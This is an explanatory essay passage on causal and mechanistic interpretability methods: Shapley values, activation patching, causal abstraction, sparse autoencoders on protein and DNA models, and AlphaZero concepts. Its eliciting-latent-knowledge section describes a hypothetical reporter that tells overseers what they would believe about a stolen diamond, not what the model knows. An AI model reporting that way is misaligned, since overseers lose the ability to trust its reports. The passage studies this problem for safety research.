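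Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values, from 2020, instead define v(S) as the model's expected output after an intervention on the patient sets the inputs in S and the effects spread to the other inputs. In the two-protein example, if protein 2 affects protein 1, setting protein 2 to 1 raises the average of protein 1 to 0.8, and the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. If it doesn't, the average stays at 0, and the scores are 1 and 0. The biology therefore determines which of the two rules gives the right scores. But the user must supply the causal order of the inputs and say which of them share a hidden cause. The scores also still divide up the model's prediction, so when the disease drives both proteins, the scores are 1 and 0 even though neither protein affects the disease.

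Sani and colleagues (2025) infer the causal diagram from data, so the user doesn't have to draw it. They describe each image by features that people can name, then run a causal discovery algorithm on those features and an image classifier's predictions. The algorithm allows for hidden common causes, and its diagram can separate features that influence the predictions from features that are only correlated with them. The user still has to choose and label the features, and to assume that the statistical independences in the data reflect the causal structure. The arrows of interest end at the classifier's prediction. For the retinal network, the method might show that blood vessel width changes the predicted sex, but it would not show why the width differs between men and women.

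The causally reliable concept bottleneck models of De Felice and colleagues build causal structure into the predictor. An ordinary concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people can name, such as "smokes" or "coughs", and then predicts the outcome from them. In the causal version, the model computes each concept from its direct causes in a causal diagram. If a doctor sets "coughs" to "no" in such a model, the predicted risk of cancer correctly stays the same, provided that the diagram is right.

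The diagram and the labelled concepts both have to be supplied. De Felice and colleagues propose to derive the diagram from observational data and background knowledge, such as the scientific literature. That could save a lot of work in a field where the causes are documented but scattered across thousands of papers. For a disease whose causes nobody has found, the literature doesn't contain the most important arrows, and the data alone will usually be consistent with several diagrams.

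## What reverse-engineering a network explains

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, unlike users of LIME or Shapley values, study the steps between a network's inputs and its output. They try to work out which calculations a trained network performs, roughly as an engineer might take apart an unfamiliar machine to learn its design.

A trained network is a structural causal model in which each neuron's activity is a known function of the activity of earlier neurons, with no hidden confounders. Researchers can set any neuron to any value and rerun the network as often as they like without harming anyone. They can therefore establish causes inside the network much more firmly than anyone can establish the causes of a disease.

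### Replacing a value inside the network

The basic experiment is activation patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the network on an input x′ and record the activity of a chosen group of neurons.
2. Run it on another input x, but overwrite that group's activity with the recorded values.
3. Compare the output with the network's usual output for x.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a notation that describes the second run as

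f(x, h_ψ ← f_ψ(x′))

Here h_ψ is the activity of the group ψ, and f_ψ(x′) is that group's activity when the input is x′. Later neurons respond to the new values as they normally would. If the output changes, the group's activity is a cause of the output. The group may still matter if the output doesn't change, because other neurons can compensate. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites a case in which backup components of a language model took over when researchers disabled the main ones. Liao and Cao also used a patch in their pendulum experiment, when they replaced the encoded energy with that of a different swing.

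A very small network can compute the predictor 0.6x for a patient's protein level x. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
predicted severity = 0.6h₁ − 0.6h₂

The first neuron is active when the protein level is above average and the second when it is below. For a patient with x = 1, the activities are 1 and 0, and the prediction is 0.6. If a researcher copies in the value of h₁ from a patient with x = 2, the prediction rises to 1.2. A few more of these patches would confirm the whole diagram, and the network would be fully explained.

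### Causes of the output and causes of the disease

This complete explanation is the same whether the protein drives the disease (world A), the disease drives the protein (world B), or a hidden condition drives both (world C). In each world, raising h₁ from 1 to 2 raises the predicted severity by 0.6, but raising the protein in a patient's blood makes the disease worse only in world A. The patch is an intervention on the network, so it identifies a cause of the prediction, but finding a cause of the disease takes an intervention on the patient.

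The same gap remains in larger networks. Suppose a network predicts a disease from the levels of ten proteins, and researchers find a neuron that averages them. The average might estimate a hidden condition that raises all ten. It might estimate the disease's severity, if the disease raises all ten, or it might just be a total, if each protein contributes a little to the disease. Patching the neuron would show how much the prediction depends on the average, but not which of these cases is true.

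The circuit is therefore a causal account of the network, but only a surrogate for a causal account of the disease. It may still help a biologist, for instance by showing that the network depends on a scanner's settings, in which case there is no point in looking for a biological cause there.

### Matching the network to an algorithm

Patching shows which parts of a network affect its output. To find out what those parts compute, researchers can compare the network with an algorithm that they have written down themselves. This approach is causal abstraction. One standard task is to look at four symbols and answer yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

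L = "the first pair matches"
R = "the second pair matches"
answer = "L and R are the same"

For the symbols A A B C, L is yes and R is no, so the answer is no. For A B C C, L is no. If a researcher puts this value of L into the first calculation, both variables become no and the answer changes to yes. She then makes the same swap in the network by copying the activity she thinks represents L from the run on A B C C into the run on A A B C. If the network's answer also changes to yes, the network matches the algorithm on that swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which they match.

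More generally, let τ be a map that translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention under consideration,

τ(network after an intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not by itself locate each of the algorithm's variables in the network. A single variable may be spread over many neurons. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It transforms the activity h with a reversible map φ, replaces part of the result and transforms it back:

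h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the chosen part replaced)

In the original method, φ is a rotation. For example, if the network represents L by the sum of two neurons' activities, a rotation can align one axis with that sum. A computer adjusts the rotation step by step until the network and the algorithm match on as many swaps as possible.

### Many explanations of one small network

If several incompatible algorithms pass these tests, a researcher who has found one of them does not know that the network works that way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. At least two simple algorithms do this:

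(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first searched it for circuits, meaning parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output. They removed everything outside a circuit and measured its error:

circuit error = 1 − share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree

Researchers found 85 circuits with an error of zero in a single network. For each circuit, they counted the ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistently with their activity. The average was 535.8 per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the network.

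They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match from the algorithm search, and none had exactly one from the circuit search.

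The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The exclusive-or network has only 18 connections, so the 85 circuits must overlap a good deal, and some may differ by little more than an idle connection. Circuit error is also a lenient test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which neurons A and B both copy the input, and the output is "A or B". Either neuron alone reproduces the network's behaviour. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two single-neuron circuits are the same size. But if a researcher sets A to 0 while the input is 1, the real network still outputs 1 because of B, whereas the circuit containing only A outputs 0. Interventions on single neurons therefore rule out both small circuits and leave the one that contains A and B.

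Tests of this kind can remove many false explanations, but probably not all. The 159 matches had already passed a test based on interventions.

The problem may persist in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They did find fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity.

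Results from 2026 on language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but identical functions in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This variety is fairly harmless, since researchers would agree about what the model computes and disagree only about where. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) obtained different circuits by varying defensible choices of analysis, and these circuits were not functionally interchangeable. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

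Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept more than one circuit as an explanation. The choice matters more to a scientist looking for causes. Suppose a network predicts a disease when a patient has exactly one of two mutations. The first algorithm might lead a biologist to look for a process in the cell that responds to either mutation and another that cancels it when both are present. The second would suggest two separate processes. Both ideas are worth testing, but the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one.

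### When any algorithm fits

The number of rival algorithms also depends on how freely researchers may translate between the network and the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no restriction on the map φ, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets some fairly mild conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
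- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm a place, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Loosely, the second condition means that a flexible enough map can identify the input from the network's activity. The map can then compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap and, by the third condition, set the network's activity so that the network produces that answer. The match comes from the map's flexibility, and the network need not contain anything like the algorithm.

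Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps in practice. In one experiment, language models had to supply the recipient's name in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched language models that could not do the task because their weights were still random. It also matched, though less well, two small models that had completed training without learning the task. On the four-symbol task, a small network with random weights matched the algorithm on over 80% of swaps.

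The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of people's names and tested it on another, it failed. In the four-symbol task, one algorithm that starts by copying the first symbol matched the network on only about half of the swaps with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their flexible map was not flexible enough for this algorithm.

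A natural response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. During training, the match with a linear map tracked the language model's performance much more closely than the match with a flexible map did. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends some such limits, and notes that nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers have found non-linear representations of causal variables in small networks, so a linear map could miss something real. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear maps, but admit they can't justify the preference formally.

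Some of the danger remains with linear maps. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can combine causally unrelated features so that the combination imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. With a slightly more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

This is a problem for a researcher studying an unexplained disease, because she has to supply the algorithm, and when nobody knows the causes, the right one may not be among the candidates. With a flexible map, she could also match her favourite theory to a network that has learned nothing. She can guard against this by repeating the search on a network with random weights and by testing the match on unfamiliar kinds of patient.

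### Splitting activity into features

Biologists usually have no complete algorithm to propose, so they more often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the first network's activity into parts without a hypothesis about what the parts are. Here, a feature is a pattern of activity inside the first network, rather than a property of its input.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a phenomenon that researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder therefore describes the activity of a layer, x, with a much longer list of features, f, most of which are zero at any moment. *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* gives the usual equations:

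f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. In the version used there, σ keeps only the largest values in f and sets the rest to zero. Other versions add a training penalty for having many active features. If two neurons are always active together, for instance, an autoencoder can reconstruct their activity more sparsely with a single feature for the pair than with a separate feature for each.

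*Certified Circuits* (2026) classifies sparse autoencoders as an observational method and patching as an interventional one. A sparse autoencoder finds patterns, called features, in the network's activity, but to learn whether a feature influences the output, researchers have to change that feature. They can do this by steering, which means setting the feature to a chosen value and letting the rest of the network respond.

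### Features in protein models

A protein language model learns from millions of natural proteins to fill in missing amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small, six-layer version of one such model, ESM-2, expanding the 320 neurons in each layer into 10,240 features. They then compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts record what is known about individual proteins, such as which amino acids bind zinc.

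For each feature and each of 433 annotated concepts, they calculated precision, the share of the feature's activations that fall on amino acids with the annotation, and recall, the share of annotated cases that the feature finds. They combined the two into a score between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Simon and Zou had to adapt recall, counting a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it. One feature, for example, is active at just two positions in a type of enzyme region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but it covers only 1.1% of the region's amino acids, so its F1 would be about 0.02 without this change. With it, both recall and F1 rise to 1. The change makes sense for a feature that identifies a region from a small part of it, but it also makes a match easier to achieve.

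A feature matched a concept if F1 exceeded 0.5 both in the proteins used to find the match and in a separate set. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 individual neurons. Together the features covered 143 concepts, while the neurons covered 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled the language model's weights and repeated the analysis, no feature matched any of these concepts, though hundreds still responded to a single type of amino acid. The matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training. Many of Sutter and colleagues' alignments would have failed this kind of control.

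Simon and Zou also steered three features that are active at every third position in collagen-like proteins, where the amino acid glycine repeats. When they increased the features' activation at one glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability three positions later. The experiment shows that the features cause the model to predict the repeat. Collagen itself has the repeat because its three chains wind tightly around each other, and only glycine is small enough to fit at the centre. Chemists know this from studying collagen's structure, and the steering experiment does not reveal it. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mostly store patterns preserved by evolution instead of the underlying physics.

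### What happens to the unmatched features

Across the layers, Swiss-Prot accounts for fewer than 20% of the features. To describe others, Simon and Zou used a general language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They showed it how strongly a feature was active in a selection of proteins, gave it Swiss-Prot's information about those proteins, and asked it to describe the feature. They then tested the description by having Claude use it to predict the feature's activity in other proteins. For 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72.

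That is a decent test of whether a description fits the feature. But Claude also received the database's information about the test proteins, so a description could succeed by naming the right protein family without identifying what its members have in common.

Labelling has since become more complete. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes how GPT-5 agents labelled all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for a much larger protein model. They assigned 3,096 to structural motifs, 2,984 to sites that bind other molecules and 1,189 to catalytic function. Eleven such categories cover about 98% of the features. However, the categories existed already, and a feature could be correctly labelled "structural motif" even if nobody knows its role in the protein, so this coverage doesn't show that biologists understand nearly everything in the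 model.

Adams (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, suggested that features which help predict a protein's properties but match no known function may belong to unknown mechanisms. Some probably do, but others might help simply by recognising the protein's family, whose members share many properties through common descent. *Interpreting features in protein language models using sparse autoencoders* (2025), an earlier version of that work, found many features that are strongly active only in particular families.

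*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines a protein model trained to predict the temperature at which a nanobody, a small antibody fragment, loses its shape. The study found that some of the model's features associated with high temperatures corresponded to known stabilising factors, such as chemical bonds that hold the chain together. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability before. The known factors make the method more credible, but the evidence for the new amino acids is still a correlation between a feature and a temperature.

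### Features in a genome model

Evo 2 is a similar model for DNA. Its developers trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of organisms (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes sparse autoencoders trained on one of the model's layers. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), the features the model learned include the boundaries of exons, which are the parts of a gene that remain in the finished RNA, and sites where proteins attach to DNA to control genes.

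Here the search starts with a concept, such as coding for protein. A researcher averages each feature's activity over stretches of DNA that biologists have annotated as coding for protein, and does the same for stretches that don't. She then subtracts the second average from the first and examines the features with the largest differences. *Contrastive feature search*, an explainer, points out that without the subtraction, the most active features in coding DNA from *E. coli* might simply reflect that the DNA is bacterial.

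One feature seemed to respond to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, an independent benchmark, tested it on other genomes. In some it was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature scored 0.636 on average, and a classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. The feature's score is impressive given that the autoencoder was trained without prophage labels, but calling it "the prophage feature" overstates how reliably it detects prophages, since it fails in some genomes.

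Feature names matter more when a doctor might act on them. Goodfire's *evee explaining genetic variants* describes simple classifiers that use Evo 2's internal activity to assess DNA variants, with explanations in terms of the biological features that a variant disrupts. If the explanation is that a variant disrupts an exon boundary, that may be a correct reason for the classifier's output and a plausible hypothesis about the patient. Confirming that her cells assemble the gene's RNA wrongly would require examining her RNA.

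### Why matching favours what is already known

Annotations are the best available check on features, since without them researchers would have only their own impressions. But each way of using them favours familiar biology. Researchers who start from a concept can find features only for concepts that have already been annotated. Starting from the features can reveal others, but there are no annotations to check them against. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 entries in 2025.

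The bias can arise before anyone examines a feature. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders per layer with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot annotations. They would have rejected an autoencoder that separated some unknown mechanism more cleanly but known ones less cleanly.

Errors are hard to judge for the same reason. When a feature is active where the database has no annotation, it counts as a false positive, but the database may be incomplete. In one protein, Simon and Zou found that a feature indicated a motif not annotated in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, confirmed the motif. Another feature suggested binding sites that no database could confirm, which Simon and Zou say need further validation.

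Selection also distorts the impression of what a model has learned. *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* switched features off inside models of gene activity and measured the effects on other features. It found that features chosen for their annotations over-represent interpretable biology, and recommends also reporting results for randomly chosen features. The measured effects were highly reproducible, with correlations of at least 0.97, as should be expected of interventions on a computer program. The links inside the models may partly follow real biological ones, since earlier work on one of the models, Geneformer, found that simulated deletion of a regulatory gene had stronger effects on the genes it binds directly. The circuit-tracing study offers 1,142 pairs of biological domains, linked in more than one model, as predictions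 for laboratories to test.

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifying that a model has learned an expected concept from discovering an unexpected one. Most evidence from protein and genome models is of the first kind. It shows that the methods can recover known biology, which is some reason to take the unlabelled features seriously, but an unlabelled feature could represent either an unknown mechanism or a quirk of the training data.

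## When a model's concepts have no human name

A biologist needs a fitting concept, such as "binds zinc", to label a feature of a protein model. When scientists understand a phenomenon poorly, that concept may not exist yet. Suppose a network that predicts the course of a disease separates patients into two groups that doctors have always treated as one. The biologist could describe the difference by listing protein levels, such as "proteins 3 and 8 are high and protein 5 is low". That description is exact, but she still wouldn't know what the patients have in common. She could instead use the nearest familiar word, such as "inflammation", which is easy to understand but partly wrong.

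Been Kim of Google DeepMind and her collaborators describe the problem with two overlapping sets. H contains the concepts that people have, and M contains those that a machine's behaviour depends on. Most interpretability research looks for concepts in the overlap. Their usual example of something in M but not in H is a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game.

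### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best test of whether people can learn such concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They then tried to teach those concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

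AlphaZero chooses a move with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and some worse alternatives. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's internal activity, and that the preferred line usually contains more of it. If z⁺ₜ is the activity at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activity at the same step of a worse one, they looked for the v that minimises

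|v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

A practical version needs a margin, since v = 0 satisfies the condition as written. Minimising the sum makes most entries of v zero. For example, suppose two neurons have activities of 3 and 1 in the preferred line and 1 and 1 in the worse one. Only the first neuron distinguishes the lines, so the second entry of v is zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

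Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured concepts that AlphaZero had learned late. Many of the candidate concepts were still familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters.

One filter tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. For each concept, the researchers collected example positions and found an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this early version, the student, on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. The student learned faster than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

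The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games and on grandmasters' games, and extracted the main patterns from each. They kept a concept only if a combination of AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more closely than a combination of the human ones, however many patterns they allowed in the combination. That removed a further 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

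Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, without any name or description of the concepts, and finally attempted new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
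| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because such a mixture of rises and falls implies at least 0.3 if the concepts are independent. The gain would probably still be more than two standard errors above zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

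It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. They think world champions are less prone to this because they already look for such moves routinely. Teaching another group of grandmasters with random AlphaZero positions, as the researchers did with the student program, would have helped to show whether the grandmasters learned the concepts or just looked for stranger moves.

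One of the puzzles illustrates a concept in play. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a good square. AlphaZero took a seemingly wasteful route, attacking with the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn and then retreating to e3. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so several moves later White could give up the queen and still stand better. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

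Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, but admit that it isn't immediately clear what its examples have in common. A grandmaster can apparently learn to use a concept that nobody can yet define, as experts often do. The study therefore passed on a skill without producing an explanation that a reader could check.

### What chess lacks as a parallel

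Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to validate a concept there than in science or medicine. The rules of chess are completely known, and AlphaZero's strength was well established, so its moves were a reasonable standard for checking answers. An eye doctor who learned to sort retinas as the retinal network does could check her answers against the patients' sex, but she would have nothing against which to check an explanation of why the eyes differ.

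A chess move is also an intervention, and AlphaZero learned by making moves and playing on from the result. A concept that separates its good plans from its bad ones is therefore about the effects of actions. The retinal network learned only from photographs, and nobody had changed the eyes to see what would happen, so a doctor who learned its concepts still wouldn't know whether they corresponded to causes.

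The method would also be hard to copy for a network that makes one prediction per photograph, because it compares plans that AlphaZero selected with plans it rejected, and such a network has no rejected plans. A researcher could compare photographs instead, but would need another way to decide which comparisons were likely to contain an interesting concept. The method also looks only for directions in the network's activity, so it would miss a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way.

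### New words for a model's concepts

Schut and colleagues avoided the need for a name by teaching from examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should instead coin new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines.

Hewitt and colleagues claim that giving a model's concepts their own names helps protect against wishful reading. In 2017 OpenAI found a single neuron whose activity followed the sentiment of a text fairly well, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment. The same habit would have helped with Evo 2's "prophage feature", which was noisy in some genomes.

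Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary words may exist for any concept, but they argue for new words because people can't think or talk efficiently if they have to repeat a paragraph each time. Having the word "house" also lets English speakers form "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are useful, but it supports a weaker claim than the "can't" in the paper's title. They also accept that naming a concept doesn't amount to understanding it, and they expect a new word to help only when the concept is just beyond what the learner already understands.

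Their method works on language models, which represent each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researcher adds a new word to the vocabulary, puts it into prompts, and supplies pairs of answers, one that fits the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

Hewitt and colleagues trained three such words for Gemma, a small language model from Google. One made Gemma meet requests for long answers much more often. Without it, Gemma never met them in the test. Another made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance of guessing a randomly chosen number. The word raised that chance substantially.

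Both of those words express human concepts, but the third, good_M, was meant to express one of Gemma's. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate its own answers out of 5 and trained the word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. Asking for "extremely good_M" answers produced an average rating of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". In one example, the first request produced an elaborate tiramisu recipe and the second a refusal to give a recipe. The difference in ratings is fairly small, and a researcher could have read the ratings and found that Gemma scores refusals low.

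### Asking a model what its new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, took the next step and asked Gemma to explain the words it had learned. They trained words for seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. To test an explanation, they replaced the new word with it in the prompt and measured how much of the original effect remained:

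gap closed = (score with the explanation − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score)

The new words themselves closed 92% of the gap on average. Longer explanations, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83%. The first one-word synonym that Gemma offered closed only 25%.

Some of the synonyms worked although no person would have chosen them. Hewitt and colleagues call these "machine-only synonyms". For example, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "answer in a single sentence". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap. The same request also reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer length from 37 sentences to 4.

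"Lack" shows that this test measures control better than it measures understanding. A word can pass because of its effect on the model, even if it misleads a human reader. The longer explanations have the same weakness. The explanation for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the training answers themselves, but it told the model to be unhelpful, cut its sentences short or reply with random words. A reader might not guess from this that the original concept was simply "incorrect".

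Most of these concepts also had names already, which allowed the researchers to judge the explanations. The concept closest to being unnamed was "an answer that Gemini would find more probable than the reference answer". Gemma produced such an answer 67% of the time when the prompt contained a trained word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. So a trained word can control a property that people would struggle to recognise, but this result doesn't show that anyone learned to recognise it.

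The method is also limited for an unexplained disease, because a medical network that reads blood tests has no vocabulary to extend. Researchers could train a language model's new word on the medical network's high-risk and low-risk patients and ask for an explanation, but they would get the language model's account of those patients rather than the medical network's. That account might be a useful hypothesis or another machine-only synonym.

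### Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers in AI safety face a similar problem when they want to question a model about things they can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a program picks the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

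To predict that video correctly, the network must take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge, because the model's predictions depend on it but its output doesn't reveal it. They propose adding a reporter, a second output that shares the network's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also report the latent knowledge accurately in cases they can't follow.

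At least two reporters would do well in that training. A direct translator converts the network's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief takes the diamond and fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

In the simple training cases, people are right about the diamond, so both reporters give the same answers and training favours neither. If people make mistakes, training favours the simulator. Suppose they label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong. Training penalises the translator for answering those 10 correctly, while the simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels.

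Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to break the tie and find a possible failure in each. One is to have the person who planned the tampering label the cases, because she knows about tricks an observer would miss. But a simulator could then learn to answer like a person who checks for every trick people can think of, and it would still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody knows.

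AI assistants could teach people the missing physics first, but discovering it in a form people can understand may take far more resources than training a network to predict. Christiano and colleagues suggest, for example, that a future version of AlphaFold might need far less computing power than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They imagine a time when training large networks is the best way to predict biological systems, and people may understand nothing about those networks except that they are accurate.

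The problem is harder when the network and people use different concepts to describe the world. ARC, the research group that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The mapping is easy if the network records what is at each point in space, because a direct translator can then find the point with the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. But the variables that predict best might include nothing that corresponds to a diamond. People would then have trouble saying which translation was correct, while a simulator wouldn't need a translation.

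Suppose researchers train a reporter on diseases that doctors understand and then ask it about one that doctors don't. A human simulator would output what a well-informed doctor would conclude from the patient's records, which the researchers could have learned by asking a doctor. A direct translator would be much more useful if the network contained relevant information. The networks in worlds A, B and C contained no information about whether the protein caused the disease, so even a direct translator could not have answered that question.

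Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to cases where the model has the relevant information and people can easily understand the question. Later experiments suggest that models often do have this information, including two from 2022 cited in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). Kadavath and colleagues found that language models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be correct, and that larger models do it better. Burns and colleagues found, without using labels, directions in models' internal activity that carry information about which statements are true. But on questions that people answer correctly, a direction that follows the truth would look much the same as one that follows what people believe.

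*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model to answer for evaluators of differing reliability, then asking it to answer for an ideal one. The training rewards the model for distinguishing the truth from what a poorly informed judge would accept. But the training data includes no ideal evaluator, so the model might instead answer for a person who is better informed but still uses the same concepts as the evaluators in training. The approach seems more promising for hidden facts about a diamond than for a mechanism that no evaluator has ever understood.

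### Do people and models converge on the same concepts?

If better predictors naturally acquired concepts that people can learn, most of these difficulties would shrink as models improved. AlphaZero provides some evidence that this happens. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network's activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded playing like a person. In Schut and colleagues' study, grandmasters also learned some concepts from AlphaZero that people apparently didn't have.

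*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging pattern in another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move. The two findings are compatible, because a network can compute familiar concepts early on and then combine them into unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar concepts probably matter more to someone who wants to know why the network chose a move.

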